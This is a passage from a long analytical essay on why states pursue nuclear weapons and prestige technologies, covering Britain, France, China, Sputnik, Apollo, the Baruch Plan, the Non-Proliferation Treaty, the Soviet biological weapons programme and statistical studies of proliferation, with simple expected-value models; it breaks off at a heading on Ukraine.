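Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and hoped that the Americans would resume cooperation. A month later the United States tested a hydrogen device, which made the British achievement look old-fashioned. Britain tested hydrogen bombs in the Pacific in November 1957 and April 1958, and in July 1958 the two governments signed an agreement to exchange nuclear weapon designs. Quinlan attributes the agreement to the Pacific tests, which had shown that Britain was technically competent. Soviet successes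 in space had also made Washington keener to pool its science with allies.

Congress amended the McMahon Act to permit the exchange, but allowed help with weapon design only for allies that had already made substantial progress on their own nuclear weapons. Only Britain had done so, and any other ally that wanted American designs would first have to build a bomb without them.

We can add this incentive to the earlier formula. Let A be the value of a former partner's technology and r the chance that success will bring it back. The state now tries if

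p(S + M + P + K + rA) − C − qL > 0

In the third column of the earlier example, the state stayed out because its result was −18. If A is 100 and r is 0.5, the expected gain rises from 0.4 × 110 = 44 to 0.4 × 160 = 64, and the result becomes 64 − 60 − 2 = +2. The state now goes ahead because it expects a reward for succeeding, even though the supplier has done nothing to make development easier.

The American decision made good sense in 1958. Britain already had a hydrogen bomb, so secrecy could no longer prevent it from getting one, and sharing designs would save an ally money. But any government that could foresee such a decision had an extra reason to defy the original refusal. Britain acted in 1947 partly in the hope of renewed cooperation, although ministers could not have been confident of it and had to wait eleven years. The precedent still has some influence. *US gatekeeping AI will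 only lead to diffusion*, a column in The Indian Express, cited it in 2026 when arguing that India should build its own AI models, after Washington had briefly cut foreigners off from an American one.

### France and the argument for independence

French physicists had done some of the best early work on fission, and several had spent the war working on the Anglo-Canadian branch of the bomb project. After 1945 neither the United States nor Britain would give France what it needed to make a bomb. Charles de Gaulle had founded a French atomic energy commission in October 1945, but he left office three months later and did not return until June 1958.

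De Gaulle gave the French bomb its public meaning, but he did not start the programme, and much of the work took place while he was out of power. Two defeats strengthened the case for a bomb. In 1954 France lost the battle of Dien Bien Phu, and with it the war in Indochina, after the United States declined to rescue the French garrison from the air. In 1956 the United States forced France and Britain to abandon their attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal, while the Soviet Union hinted that it might fire rockets at them. In April 1958, weeks before de Gaulle's return, Prime Minister Félix Gaillard ordered preparations for a test in early 1960.

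De Gaulle's case for a French bomb began with security. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, he doubted that any president would risk those cities to defend Europe, and in 1961 he asked Kennedy whether he would really trade New York for Paris. He also held that a state that left its defence to others was hardly a state, and in a 1959 lecture at the École Militaire he said that the defence of France had to be French. After the first French test, in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960, he cabled that France was "stronger and prouder" since that morning. He seems to have seen no need to rank security and pride.

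By the time France tested its atomic bomb, the world had seen more than two hundred nuclear tests, some of them of hydrogen bombs. The French bomb was years out of date, and American Heritage remarks that it seemed almost too primitive to inspire awe. But people were watching for whether a country had the bomb at all, and a newspaper headline still placed France alongside the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain as a nuclear power.

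Testing in the Sahara did France some diplomatic harm. The three existing nuclear powers had voluntarily stopped testing in 1958, and *Britain's Safety Arguments*, a history of the Sahara test, describes France as going against several international trends, including the end of colonial rule in Africa. A government that cared only about the approval of others would have hesitated, so the decision fits better with a desire for the weapon itself, or with a pride that did not depend on that approval.

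Hymans, who uses France as one of his cases, explains such choices by how leaders conceive of their nation's identity. That would help to explain why, as Quinlan noticed, France bore a nuclear burden almost always several times Britain's, and with much less visible agonising. Quinlan admits, though, that he does not know all the detail of France's internal debates. Another, simpler explanation for the higher cost is that after 1958 Britain had American help and France mostly did not.

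### China and Project 596

China had the strongest security case of the three. During the Korean War, American officials had hinted at using nuclear weapons against it. In January 1955, during a crisis over islands held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan, Mao Zedong and his colleagues decided to build a bomb. Two months later President Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons against strictly military targets, as one would use a bullet. Mao told colleagues in 1956 that China needed the bomb if it did not want others to bully it.

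At first China expected to get much of the technology from the Soviet Union. In October 1957 Moscow agreed to supply a sample bomb and technical data, and Soviet engineers helped to design and equip Chinese nuclear plants. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote that it would not send the bomb, citing its negotiations with the West over a test ban. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was also alarmed by Mao's apparent readiness to risk a nuclear war. In the summer of 1960 he recalled all Soviet specialists in China, including those on the nuclear programme.

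The Chinese named their bomb project 596, for the year and month of the letter. The name is good evidence of resentment, and more revealing than a public boast, because it was secret and nobody could have chosen it to impress foreigners. It was meant for the people doing the work, so it points to pride rather than prestige. It explains less about why China wanted a bomb, because China had decided to build one more than four years before the letter arrived.

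The Soviet refusal came during a famine that killed tens of millions of people, and in 1961 Chinese leaders argued over whether to postpone the weapons programme. Chen Yi, the foreign minister, wanted to continue even if the Chinese had to pawn their trousers, and said that a bomb would let him straighten his back. Like Bevin's, this remark comes from a colleague's recollection. Both men wanted the bomb partly to strengthen their position in negotiations, which is a matter of security as much as pride when the other side is making threats.

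China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. Its government announced the test the same day, said American nuclear threats had forced it to act, and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. The danger was real, since Kennedy's officials had considered attacking China's nuclear plants before they could produce a bomb. The Soviet Union had given China a good deal of equipment and training before cutting off its help. The cutoff made Chinese leaders more determined, and they kept most of what they had already learned.

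### Sputnik and the missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It was a metal ball 23 inches across, with a radio transmitter and no scientific instruments. Soviet engineers had more advanced designs but built this one in a month to be first.

*Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition* (Barnhart, 2022) quotes American officials warning from 1953 onwards that whoever launched the first satellite would gain enormous prestige. The US Army could probably have launched one in 1956, but Eisenhower preferred to use a research rocket so that the launch would look scientific, and he gave priority to long-range missiles. He also stood to gain from coming second, because a Soviet satellite passing over other countries would set a precedent for the spy satellites he was secretly developing.

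Thirty-eight days before Sputnik, the Soviet Union announced that it could fire a missile to any part of the globe. The missile was the more dangerous achievement, but the world's press gave it comparatively little attention. Sputnik caused an uproar, although American officials learned almost nothing new from it about Soviet military power. People could hear its signal on the radio and watch it cross the sky. The public may have been calmer than Washington. In a Gallup poll the month Sputnik was launched, only half of Americans said they were surprised that the Soviets had been first, and Barnhart reports that historians now see the panic as mostly confined to the elite.

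Eisenhower called a space race unnecessary and wasteful, but gradually joined it. He asked Congress for an extra $1.3 billion for defence, mostly for missiles, and admitted that two-thirds of it was more to steady public opinion than to meet a real need. He pressed for a quick satellite launch despite warnings from scientists, and in December 1957 the rocket carrying the satellite blew up two seconds after lift-off.

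The uproar also fed the belief in a "missile gap", with the United States falling behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles. In August 1958 American intelligence analysts officially estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 of them ready for use in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. In February 1960 they forecast 140 to 200 for the middle of 1961. In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, they cut their estimate of the existing force to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians usually give the real number as four, fewer than the United States had.

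Part of the error was honest, since nobody knew what Moscow had ordered and the early estimates described what Soviet factories could produce. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country by May 1960, when the Soviets shot one down and the flights stopped. The first Soviet missile was so clumsy that Khrushchev built very few and waited for a better one. Meanwhile, he boasted of turning missiles out like sausages, an easy way to frighten people who could not check his claim.

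Officials also had reason to prefer a high figure. Suppose that underestimating the Soviet force would cause a loss U, perhaps a lost war, and overestimating it would cause a loss O, some wasted money. If q is the chance that the high forecast is right, planning on it has the lower expected loss whenever qU is greater than (1 − q)O, or q is greater than O/(O + U). If U is nine times O, any chance above 10 per cent is enough. A cautious official may therefore act on a forecast that he thinks is probably wrong, and the public then hears it as a prediction.

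Others had more to gain from high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. Air Force intelligence usually argued for the highest, which supported its requests for missiles and bombers, while the Army and Navy, which were competing for the same money, tended to argue for lower ones. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary who hoped to become president, gave figures well above the CIA's. One of his sources was a former aide who now worked for the company that built the Atlas missile. An aide to Lyndon Johnson, another Democratic senator who hoped to become president, advised him that Sputnik and the state of the American space programme would devastate the Republicans if handled properly. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Secret flights had given Eisenhower grounds to think the fears were exaggerated, but he would not reveal the flights.

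It is hard to establish how far these people believed what they said, since the evidence was uncertain enough for a sincere person to choose the figure that suited him. Belief in the missile gap persisted after it had stopped being useful to Kennedy. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, caused an embarrassing fuss in February 1961 by telling reporters that there was no gap. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 missiles of a new type.

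### Apollo

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. A week later an American-backed invasion of Cuba collapsed at the Bay of Pigs. On 20 April Kennedy sent a one-page memorandum to Johnson, now his vice-president, listing several possible space programmes, including a Moon landing. He asked whether there was any "which promises dramatic results in which we could win", not which would be most useful to science or defence.

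McNamara replied that great achievements in space brought national prestige even when their scientific, commercial or military value was marginal. Johnson, who recommended going to the Moon, argued that the world saw whoever was second in space as second in everything. On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade.

Kennedy's reasons are clearer still in a tape recording of a White House meeting on 21 November 1962. James Webb, the head of NASA, the space agency, would not agree that the Moon landing was its top priority. He wanted the United States to lead in space generally, which meant a broader programme of science. Kennedy replied that the country had been claiming to lead in space for years and nobody believed it, because the Soviets had the big rocket and had launched the first satellite. He said that almost everything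 NASA did should help it reach the Moon before the Russians. He told Webb that otherwise they should not be spending so much money, because "I am not that interested in space".

Kennedy's remarks are unusually good evidence of a leader's motive, because he said this in private, to officials who wanted to hear something else, and it had consequences for the budget. He knew he was being recorded, since he had installed the recorder himself, but he had little reason to pretend to be indifferent to science. He had also looked at other ways of impressing the world. According to Barnhart, he would have chosen something more useful on Earth, such as desalinating seawater, if it had been equally dramatic, and he would have funded foreign aid or medical programmes instead of space if Congress had been willing to pay for them.

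Apollo served political and economic interests as well as national prestige. Kennedy had attacked Eisenhower for letting the country fall behind and could expect similar attacks himself, and NASA, its contractors and their congressmen all gained from the spending. These interests helped to keep the programme going after Kennedy's death. Apollo cost about $25 billion at the time, well over $200 billion in today's money, and space spending took more than 4 per cent of the federal budget at its peak in the mid-1960s. Two Americans walked on the Moon on 20 July 1969.

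### Prestige as a costly public signal

O'Neill defines prestige as depending on what people think others think, which helps to explain why governments choose such projects. In an article for the Institute for Advanced Study, he describes searching historical studies for achievements that had brought countries prestige and finding colonies, aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines, supersonic airliners and space programmes. Most of these clearly succeed or fail, as a Moon landing does, whereas there is no single day when everyone can see that a country has become well educated.

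O'Neill argues that prestige is most useful to a state when others want to join whichever side they expect most of the rest to join. Johnson saw the Cold War this way, and thought countries would line up with whoever they believed was the leader. There were signs of this after Sputnik, when support for neutrality in France rose from 39 to 57 per cent in a year. But France stayed in the Western alliance despite this shift in opinion, so Mercer's doubt about whether prestige gains a state anything abroad still stands. Barnhart leaves open how much lasting effect Apollo had.

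A technology's expense can be part of its attraction. Gilady's *The Price of Prestige* compares flashy space programmes and unnecessary weapons to Veblen goods, luxuries that people want more as the price rises. One explanation is that the expense acts as a signal. Suppose a reputation for great technical power is worth 50 to any state, and a Moon landing costs a strong state 40 and a weak one 80. Only the strong state will find a landing worthwhile, so observers can infer strength from it. If progress cuts the weak state's cost to 45, both states will find a landing worthwhile, and observers can no longer use it to tell them apart.

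By this reasoning, when denial raises the cost of a technology, it also makes success more impressive, because fewer states could have managed it without help. O'Neill makes a similar point about coercion, warning that outside pressure on a nuclear programme increases the prestige a government can win by defying it. In the earlier formula, P rises along with C. O'Neill also notes that a state can sometimes show its ability better by holding back, but only if everyone already believes it could succeed.

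Barnhart explains when one state's display sets off another's. In an ordinary arms race, a state responds quickly to threats. In what she calls a prestige race, the leading state is content with the status quo and reacts slowly until a near-equal achieves something spectacular in a field on which the leader's reputation depends. The leader then tends to overspend. Eisenhower's reluctance and Kennedy's enthusiasm fit this pattern well, but Barnhart built the theory largely around their decisions, so they are not an independent test of it.

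### Telling pride from security

Separating the wish for status from other motives is a known methodological problem, and it is one of the main puzzles in Beaumont's dissertation on how states compete for status. These theories suggest four things to look for.

The first sign of pride is publicity. A weapon can protect a country if only its enemies know about it, but prestige requires a large audience that understands what it is seeing. The second is timing, since a state moved by pride should act after a public embarrassment even when the danger has not changed. Speed alone is weak evidence of pride because fear can also make states move quickly. *Technological Change and the International System*, which covers two hundred years, finds that countries adopt new technology faster when power is spread among more states, and attributes this to their fear of attack or coercion. The third sign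 is a preference for a visible product over a more useful one, and the fourth is an unwillingness to accept a substitute that would do the same job. Apollo and the French bomb differ greatly on these signs.

| | What pride would predict | Apollo | French bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | A wide audience and an achievement anyone can grasp | Yes | Yes, but deterrence needs publicity too |
| Timing | Action after an embarrassment, without a new danger | Yes, after Gagarin and the Bay of Pigs | Unclear, since the defeats of 1954 and 1956 also showed the limits of American support |
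| Visible over useful | Spending on display at the expense of practical value | Yes, the landing came before weather satellites | No, France paid for forces it could use |
| Substitute | Refusal of anything that lacks the same glory | Mostly | Yes, but the substitute had conditions |

Apollo passes nearly every test, except that in September 1963 Kennedy proposed a joint Soviet-American expedition to the Moon, which would have given up the victory he had told Webb was the whole point. He may have been worried about the cost, or thought the offer itself would bring credit. The Soviet government did not take up the offer, so we don't know whether he would have accepted a shared expedition.

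For France, the third test counts against pride as the main motive. A government that wanted only the title of nuclear power could have stopped after a few explosions. France went on to buy bombers, then missiles in hardened silos, and submarines that few people would ever see but that could survive a surprise attack.

The substitute test cannot show whether pride or caution led de Gaulle to refuse American missiles. In December 1962 the United States agreed to sell Britain its submarine-launched Polaris missile and offered France similar terms. Britain accepted and fitted its own warheads. De Gaulle refused in January 1963, although building an equivalent would take France years and cost far more. The missiles came with an obligation to assign them to NATO, however, and France did not yet have the submarines or suitable warheads. More importantly, de Gaulle argued that France could not rely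 on the United States for its security, and anyone who believed that would refuse an American missile out of caution as well as pride.

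## 1946 to 2025: Attempts to reduce states' demand for nuclear and biological weapons

While Britain, France and China were building nuclear weapons, other governments tried to make them less attractive. The United States led most of these attempts. It offered to put the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry under international ownership, then shared civilian reactors and promised to defend its allies. In 1968 it joined the Soviet Union and Britain in sponsoring the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which combined several of these ideas. Kennedy had warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only ten have ever built them, and one, South Africa, destroyed its own. These offers may be a large part of why so few countries did, but nobody has shown how large.

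### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a group of advisers to the US State Department, with Oppenheimer as its leading scientist, reported on how the world might control atomic energy. They wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and dangerous plants in every country, leaving only harmless work under national control. They rejected a ban on bombs enforced by inspectors because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. Inspectors would have to guess the owners' intentions, and every government would suspect its neighbours. Under international ownership, a government could still seize the plants on its soil, but everyone would see it happen and have time to respond.

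Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, and Baruch made it tougher. He demanded guaranteed punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council, including the Soviet Union, could veto. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, once the controls were working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead that governments first ban atomic bombs, destroy all existing ones within three months, and then work out the controls.

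Either order would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own programme and let foreigners survey its uranium while the United States still had bombs. Even after the United States had given up its last bomb, its engineers would have known how to build another, which Soviet engineers did not yet know. Without a veto, the Soviet Union could also expect to lose any vote on punishment, since most members of the United Nations then sided with the United States. Under Gromyko's order, the United States would have given up its main counterweight to the Soviet army in return for a promise that nobody could check.

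In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without them. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the original report, believed that Baruch's additions had made a refusal almost certain. But the additions may not have mattered much, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme to catch up with the United States ten months before Baruch spoke, and the plan would have required him to abandon it and trust American promises.

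### Reactors and promises of protection

In December 1953 Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to a new international agency, which would help other countries to use it for electricity, medicine and farming. His programme, Atoms for Peace, led to the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. The United States and its competitors supplied research reactors and training to dozens of countries, which promised to use them peacefully and, increasingly, let inspectors check. Washington wanted to reduce the demand for bombs, but it also hoped for export orders and a propaganda success against Moscow.

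The recipients gained a reason to cooperate, but also trained engineers and, in some cases, plutonium. In 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that ran with American heavy water. Canada ended its nuclear assistance at once, and Sagan notes that India had not prepared for this.

Security guarantees address a different motive, the fear of attack. The United States promised to defend its West European allies in 1949 and extended the promise to Japan and South Korea in the 1950s. A guarantee can replace a bomb only if the ally believes that its protector would risk nuclear retaliation to defend it. De Gaulle did not believe that the United States would take that risk for France.

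South Korea also came to doubt the American guarantee. In the early 1970s the United States withdrew an army division from the country and began to improve relations with China, apparently at Taiwan's expense. President Park Chung-hee feared that the United States would abandon South Korea next, and he started a secret nuclear weapons programme. According to *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, a 2025 article by Niv Farago, Washington made him back down in the mid-1970s by threatening to abandon South Korea. A guarantee can therefore restrain an ally both by making it safer, which lowers S in the earlier formula, and by giving the protector something to take away, which raises L. The fact that protected states rarely build bombs does not by itself show whether they feel safe or fear losing their protector.

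### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a bargain between the five states that had tested nuclear weapons by 1967 and its other members. The other members promise in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, or to seek help in making them. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to exchanging the relevant technology. All members, including the five, promise in Article VI to pursue "negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. Article II applies immediately and inspectors can check compliance, but Article VI has no deadline. Some proposals for governing AI have since copied the treaty's exchange of restraint for benefits.

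The non-nuclear members also make a bargain with one another. Kaplow (2014) describes many international agreements as exchanges in which each state gives something up in return for the others doing the same. Suppose two neighbours both value being the only one with a bomb at 4, neither having one at 3, both having one at 2, and being the only one without at 1. If its neighbour keeps the treaty, a state gets 3 by keeping it too. If the state cheats, it gets 4 if the cheating stays secret, but only 2 if the neighbour finds out in time to build a bomb as well. If f is the chance of being found out in time, cheating is worth 2f + 4(1 − f), or 4 − 2f, on average, so keeping the treaty is better whenever f is greater than one half.

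Inspections can reduce states' demand for nuclear weapons without physically preventing anyone from building them. They need to catch cheating only often enough that states decide it isn't worth the risk. Each state must also believe that its neighbour has reached the same conclusion. Kaplow theorises that states watch how well other treaty members comply and revise their own willingness to comply as they learn more.

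### The biological weapons ban and the secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 applied the same ban to every member, so it had none of the inequality of the nuclear treaty, but it also had no inspections. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons for the United States in 1969 and ordered the military to destroy its stocks, partly because he thought biological weapons were of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union signed the convention, but around the same time its leaders approved a large new biological weapons programme and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation. At its height the whole programme may have employed as many as 60,000 people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on bad meat. President Yeltsin acknowledged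 the programme in 1992.

Soviet officials distrusted the American renunciation. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated to the United States, wrote in his memoirs that he and his colleagues took for granted that the Americans were cheating too. He said he stopped believing this only in December 1991, when he visited the American sites and found no weapons work. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that the FBI had helped create this belief by using double agents to feed Moscow false reports that the American programme had continued after the renunciation.

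Scientists had their own reasons to want the programme. Trofim Lysenko, a favourite of Stalin's who rejected genetics, had held the field back for decades, and Soviet genetics laboratories were far behind Western ones. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, told the military and the party leadership that the new molecular biology could produce weapons. The military then paid for equipment and posts that scientists could not have obtained through civilian funding.

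Distrust alone does not explain what the leaders did. A government that feared American cheating had good reason to demand inspections, yet Moscow resisted them throughout the negotiations. But it resisted foreign inspectors in most arms talks of the period, and the Western governments also settled for a treaty without them. With f close to zero in the calculation above, cheating was tempting for anyone who thought biological weapons useful, and a government had no way to reassure itself that its rivals were complying. The programme's lobby could therefore make its case without much fear of contradiction.

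### Sagan's three models

Sagan proposed his three causes to challenge the common view that threats alone explain nuclear programmes. He built a model around each cause, and each model implies a different remedy.

| | Security | Domestic politics | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why a state builds | A rival threatens it and no ally covers the danger | Laboratories, military services or politicians gain from a programme | The bomb marks a modern or great power |
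| Why a state stops | The threat fades or an ally takes care of it | A new government or coalition gains from restraint | The bomb now marks an outlaw |
| Recommended measure | Guarantees to allies | Aid with conditions, honest figures on cost, other work for weapons scientists | Disarmament by the nuclear powers, and other sources of prestige |
| Importance of Article VI | Hardly any | It gives opponents of the bomb an argument at home | It shapes what governments consider legitimate |

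Many of these measures can run side by side, but promising allies nuclear protection conflicts with trying to make nuclear weapons illegitimate. Allies facing a strong conventional army want the United States to be ready to use nuclear weapons first. Each time an American president repeats that threat, he also tells other governments that making nuclear threats is part of being a great power. Sagan thought the United States would eventually have to either wean its allies off nuclear protection or stop trying to make the weapons illegitimate.

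He tested the models against particular decisions. For France, he notes that two of the key steps, in December 1954 and May 1955, came before the Suez crisis that is usually used to explain them. West Germany, Italy, Sweden and several other capable European states faced much the same Soviet threat and did not build a bomb. In India, a very small group of advisers and scientists prepared the 1974 explosion. The defence minister learned of the final decision about ten days before the explosion, and nobody asked the armed forces how a bomb would affect their plans. Indira Gandhi's government was deeply unpopular at the time. In a poll the following month, 90 per cent of people who knew of the explosion said they were personally proud of it, and her support rose by a third.

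Security alone does not easily explain why South Africa built nuclear weapons and then gave them up. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that his predecessors had built six bombs because of Soviet expansion and the Cuban troops who arrived in Angola in 1975. But research had begun in 1971 on the authority of the minister of mines, and the prime minister approved the building of explosive devices in 1974. The first device was too big for an aircraft to carry, which suggests that the military had not asked for the programme. De Klerk moved towards dismantling the weapons in September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell, and his officials burned the records before announcing that the programme had existed. Sagan infers that they feared leaving the bombs to a government led by the African National Congress.

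Sagan concedes that the security model best explains the largest number of cases, but he argues that a policy based only on that model will fail in the others.

### Identity, trade and the defence of the security model

Hymans thinks leaders choose the bomb out of fear and pride together, and he was more specific than Sagan about who those leaders are. He calls them oppositional nationalists, who see their country as locked in conflict with a foreign enemy and believe their country is at least that enemy's equal. Both motives matter because a leader who was only afraid would be inclined to look for a protector, while pride alone would give him no urgent reason to act. Such a leader's demand for the bomb is hard to reduce, since a security guarantee would offend him as much as it reassured him. But few leaders are like this, so most governments need less dissuading than is usually supposed.

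Etel Solingen looked instead at how governments hope to stay in power. In a 1994 article that Sagan relies on, she argued that a coalition of banks, exporters and finance ministries wants access to foreign markets and does not want a costly nuclear programme that frightens investors. Argentina and Brazil both had nuclear programmes that could have led to weapons, run largely for the benefit of the military and the atomic industry. Civilian governments with liberal economic plans gave them up. Argentina did so even though its recent defeat by a nuclear power in the Falklands War ought to have made it want a bomb more. If Solingen is right, trade and investment can reduce demand for nuclear weapons, but only where the people who profit from them hold power.

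In a 2025 article, Farago replies to Sagan case by case. He argues that Britain's victory in the Falklands helped bring down the Argentine junta, and that the more liberal, democratic government that followed was also safer because it had better relations with its former enemies. In South Africa, the military took over the programme and redesigned the weapon once the communist threat appeared. India's prime minister did ask the superpowers for protection after China's first test in 1964, and Indian analysts say Indira Gandhi's failure to get it helped persuade her to go ahead.

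In Iran, war overrode a sincere objection to nuclear weapons that came from the country's leader. Ayatollah Khomeini considered the weapons contrary to Islam and cut back the shah's nuclear programme after the 1979 revolution. Iraq invaded in 1980 and later used chemical weapons, while both superpowers and several European states continued to help Iraq. Iran revived the programme in 1984, with Khomeini still in charge, and later bought centrifuges through A. Q. Khan. In October 1988 the speaker of parliament, Rafsanjani, told the Revolutionary Guard that the world's moral teachings were not very effective once a war became serious.

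Farago's other main case is less convincing. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its nuclear programme in exchange for fuel, two civilian reactors and better relations, although its generals objected. Farago calls this a security decision because the economy was collapsing and the regime might have fallen with it. He also counts de Klerk's wish to keep the bombs from his successors as a security motive. This definition is so broad that a threat to a government's hold on power counts as a threat to the state, and hardly any decision could be evidence against the model. The deal broke down in 2002, after each side had failed to keep important promises, and North Korea has since tested six nuclear devices.

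Arms Control Wonk's *War and Proliferation* (2011) offers a more modest version of the security argument. Domestic politics and norms can divide a country over the bomb for years, but a war or severe crisis tends to settle the dispute in favour of building it unless the country has a reliable protector. Pakistan began its programme after India defeated it in 1971. Debs and Monteiro's *Nuclear Politics* (2016) opens with two similar remarks. A Brazilian navy minister said that building a bomb would be stupid because Brazil had no threats. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's prime minister, said in 1974 that his country would not ruin its economy for a nuclear programme if it had enough conventional arms. But Bhutto had already started the programme and wanted Washington to lift its embargo on arms sales, so his remark is better evidence that he wanted conventional arms than that they would have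 satisfied him.

### The statistical evidence

Case studies let a writer choose the country that suits the theory. From 2004 political scientists tried to avoid this by comparing all states at once. *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) covered about 150 countries from 1945 to 2000 and separated three stages: exploring the possibility of weapons, pursuing them and acquiring them. It used hazard models, which estimate a state's chance of reaching a stage in a given year if it has not already done so, and how much its circumstances change that chance. States with enduring rivals and frequent military disputes were more likely to move towards the bomb. States with a great-power ally or an economy open to trade were less likely to, which agrees with both the security model and Solingen's argument.

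*Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Jo and Gartzke, 2007) examines separately which states start nuclear weapons programmes and which acquire the weapons. Security concerns mattered for both. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a programme, but the study did not find that the treaty had reduced proliferation worldwide. The difference between members and non-members may reflect only which states were willing to join, since signing is easy for states that do not want nuclear weapons.

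The two studies found little support for Sagan's domestic politics explanation. Jo and Gartzke called claims about its influence on these decisions "much exaggerated". Way and Weeks (2012) thought the tests had missed the effect by comparing democracies with all other governments. When they separated out dictators who rule personally, with no party or junta to restrain them, they found that these leaders were considerably more likely to pursue the bomb.

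Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber made the most direct test of security guarantees in 2014, combining statistics with a study of South Korea. They found that states with a guarantee were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Gartzke and Kroenig, introducing the journal issue in which the test appeared, treat the result as unsurprising and note that most authors in the issue worked from measures developed by Singh and Way or Jo and Gartzke. Agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because studies that share data tend to share its mistakes.

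The small number of cases is a bigger difficulty. In an invented example, 2 of 40 states protected by a guarantee start a programme, as do 14 of 110 unprotected states. The rates are 5 and 12.7 per cent, so protection seems to cut the risk by 61 per cent. If a historian discovers that one of the 14 had a guarantee, and for simplicity the group sizes stay the same, the rates become 7.5 and 11.8 per cent and the apparent benefit falls to 37 per cent. Scholars disagree about far more than one case, because exploring a bomb can mean as little as commissioning a few reports.

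Protectors also choose whom to protect. Suppose that endangered states start programmes 30 per cent of the time and safe ones 5 per cent, and that a guarantee halves the risk. If all endangered states and no safe ones receive guarantees, 15 per cent of protected states will start a programme, compared with 5 per cent of unprotected ones. The guarantee would appear to triple the risk even though it halved it. The bias can also run the other way, because a protector may require a state to show restraint before protecting it. West Germany renounced making nuclear weapons in 1954, as part of the arrangements for joining NATO. Statisticians can adjust for dangers they can measure, such as past disputes, but not for what a government privately fears or has already decided.

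In 2016 a political scientist put 31 of the variables in this literature through harsher tests. One test, extreme bounds analysis, repeats the calculation with many combinations of the other variables, to see whether a result depends on which ones are included. Another, cross-validation, fits a model to some of the cases and checks its predictions against the rest. A third, the random forest, builds many decision trees from random parts of the data and measures which variables improve their forecasts. Fewer than half of the 31 variables explained the existing pattern well, and even fewer helped to predict it.

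That result is less surprising than it sounds, because if someone tests 31 useless variables at the usual 5 per cent threshold, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95³¹, or about 80 per cent. There are also three times as many variables as states that have built the bomb. A weak predictor can still be a real cause, but the statistics give little help in choosing between the models, and they cannot show how much a particular guarantee matters in a particular country.

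### Does sharing technology feed the demand?

*Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that suppliers mostly gave help for strategic reasons. A related dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, found that alliances and shared enemies made an agreement more likely. States were more likely to receive technology if they were pursuing nuclear weapons and less likely if they had legally renounced them, although Article IV assumes that help with civilian nuclear power rewards restraint.

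In other work Fuhrmann argued that the help itself raises the risk. A state with reactors and trained staff can build a bomb more cheaply, and may be tempted to do so if it later gets into a dangerous dispute. In 2014 Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow similarly found that the IAEA's technical cooperation, one of its core activities, made nuclear proliferation more likely. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig found that transfers bearing directly on weapons had the same effect.

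*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) finds that countries with nuclear power have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons than countries without it. The paper accepts that an energy programme gives a state more technical ability, but argues that the programme also brings inspectors and foreign attention, which make a secret weapons effort easier to detect. It also makes the state dependent on foreign fuel and parts, so sanctions would hurt more.

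The two sides describe different terms of the same calculation. In the second column of the earlier table, the state goes ahead with a result of +2. Suppose a supplier then offers the state civilian benefits worth 10, which it would lose if it built a bomb. The help also raises the bomb program's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.5 and cuts its cost from 40 to 34. The expected gain is now 0.5 × 110 = 55, and the result is 55 − 34 − 2 − 10 = +9, so the offer makes the bomb more attractive. If inspections and dependence also raise the chance of punishment from 0.1 to 0.5 and the loss from 20 to 40, the result becomes 55 − 34 − 20 − 10 = −9, and the state stays out.

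By this reasoning, sharing technology is safest when the supplier can see how the recipient uses it and can withdraw something the recipient needs, and most dangerous when the lasting benefit is knowledge. The statistical findings on both sides also leave the direction of causation unclear. If states that already want a bomb seek out civilian technology and suppliers willingly provide it, aid and weapons programmes will occur together even where the aid did not create the desire for a bomb.

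### Ukraine's assurances

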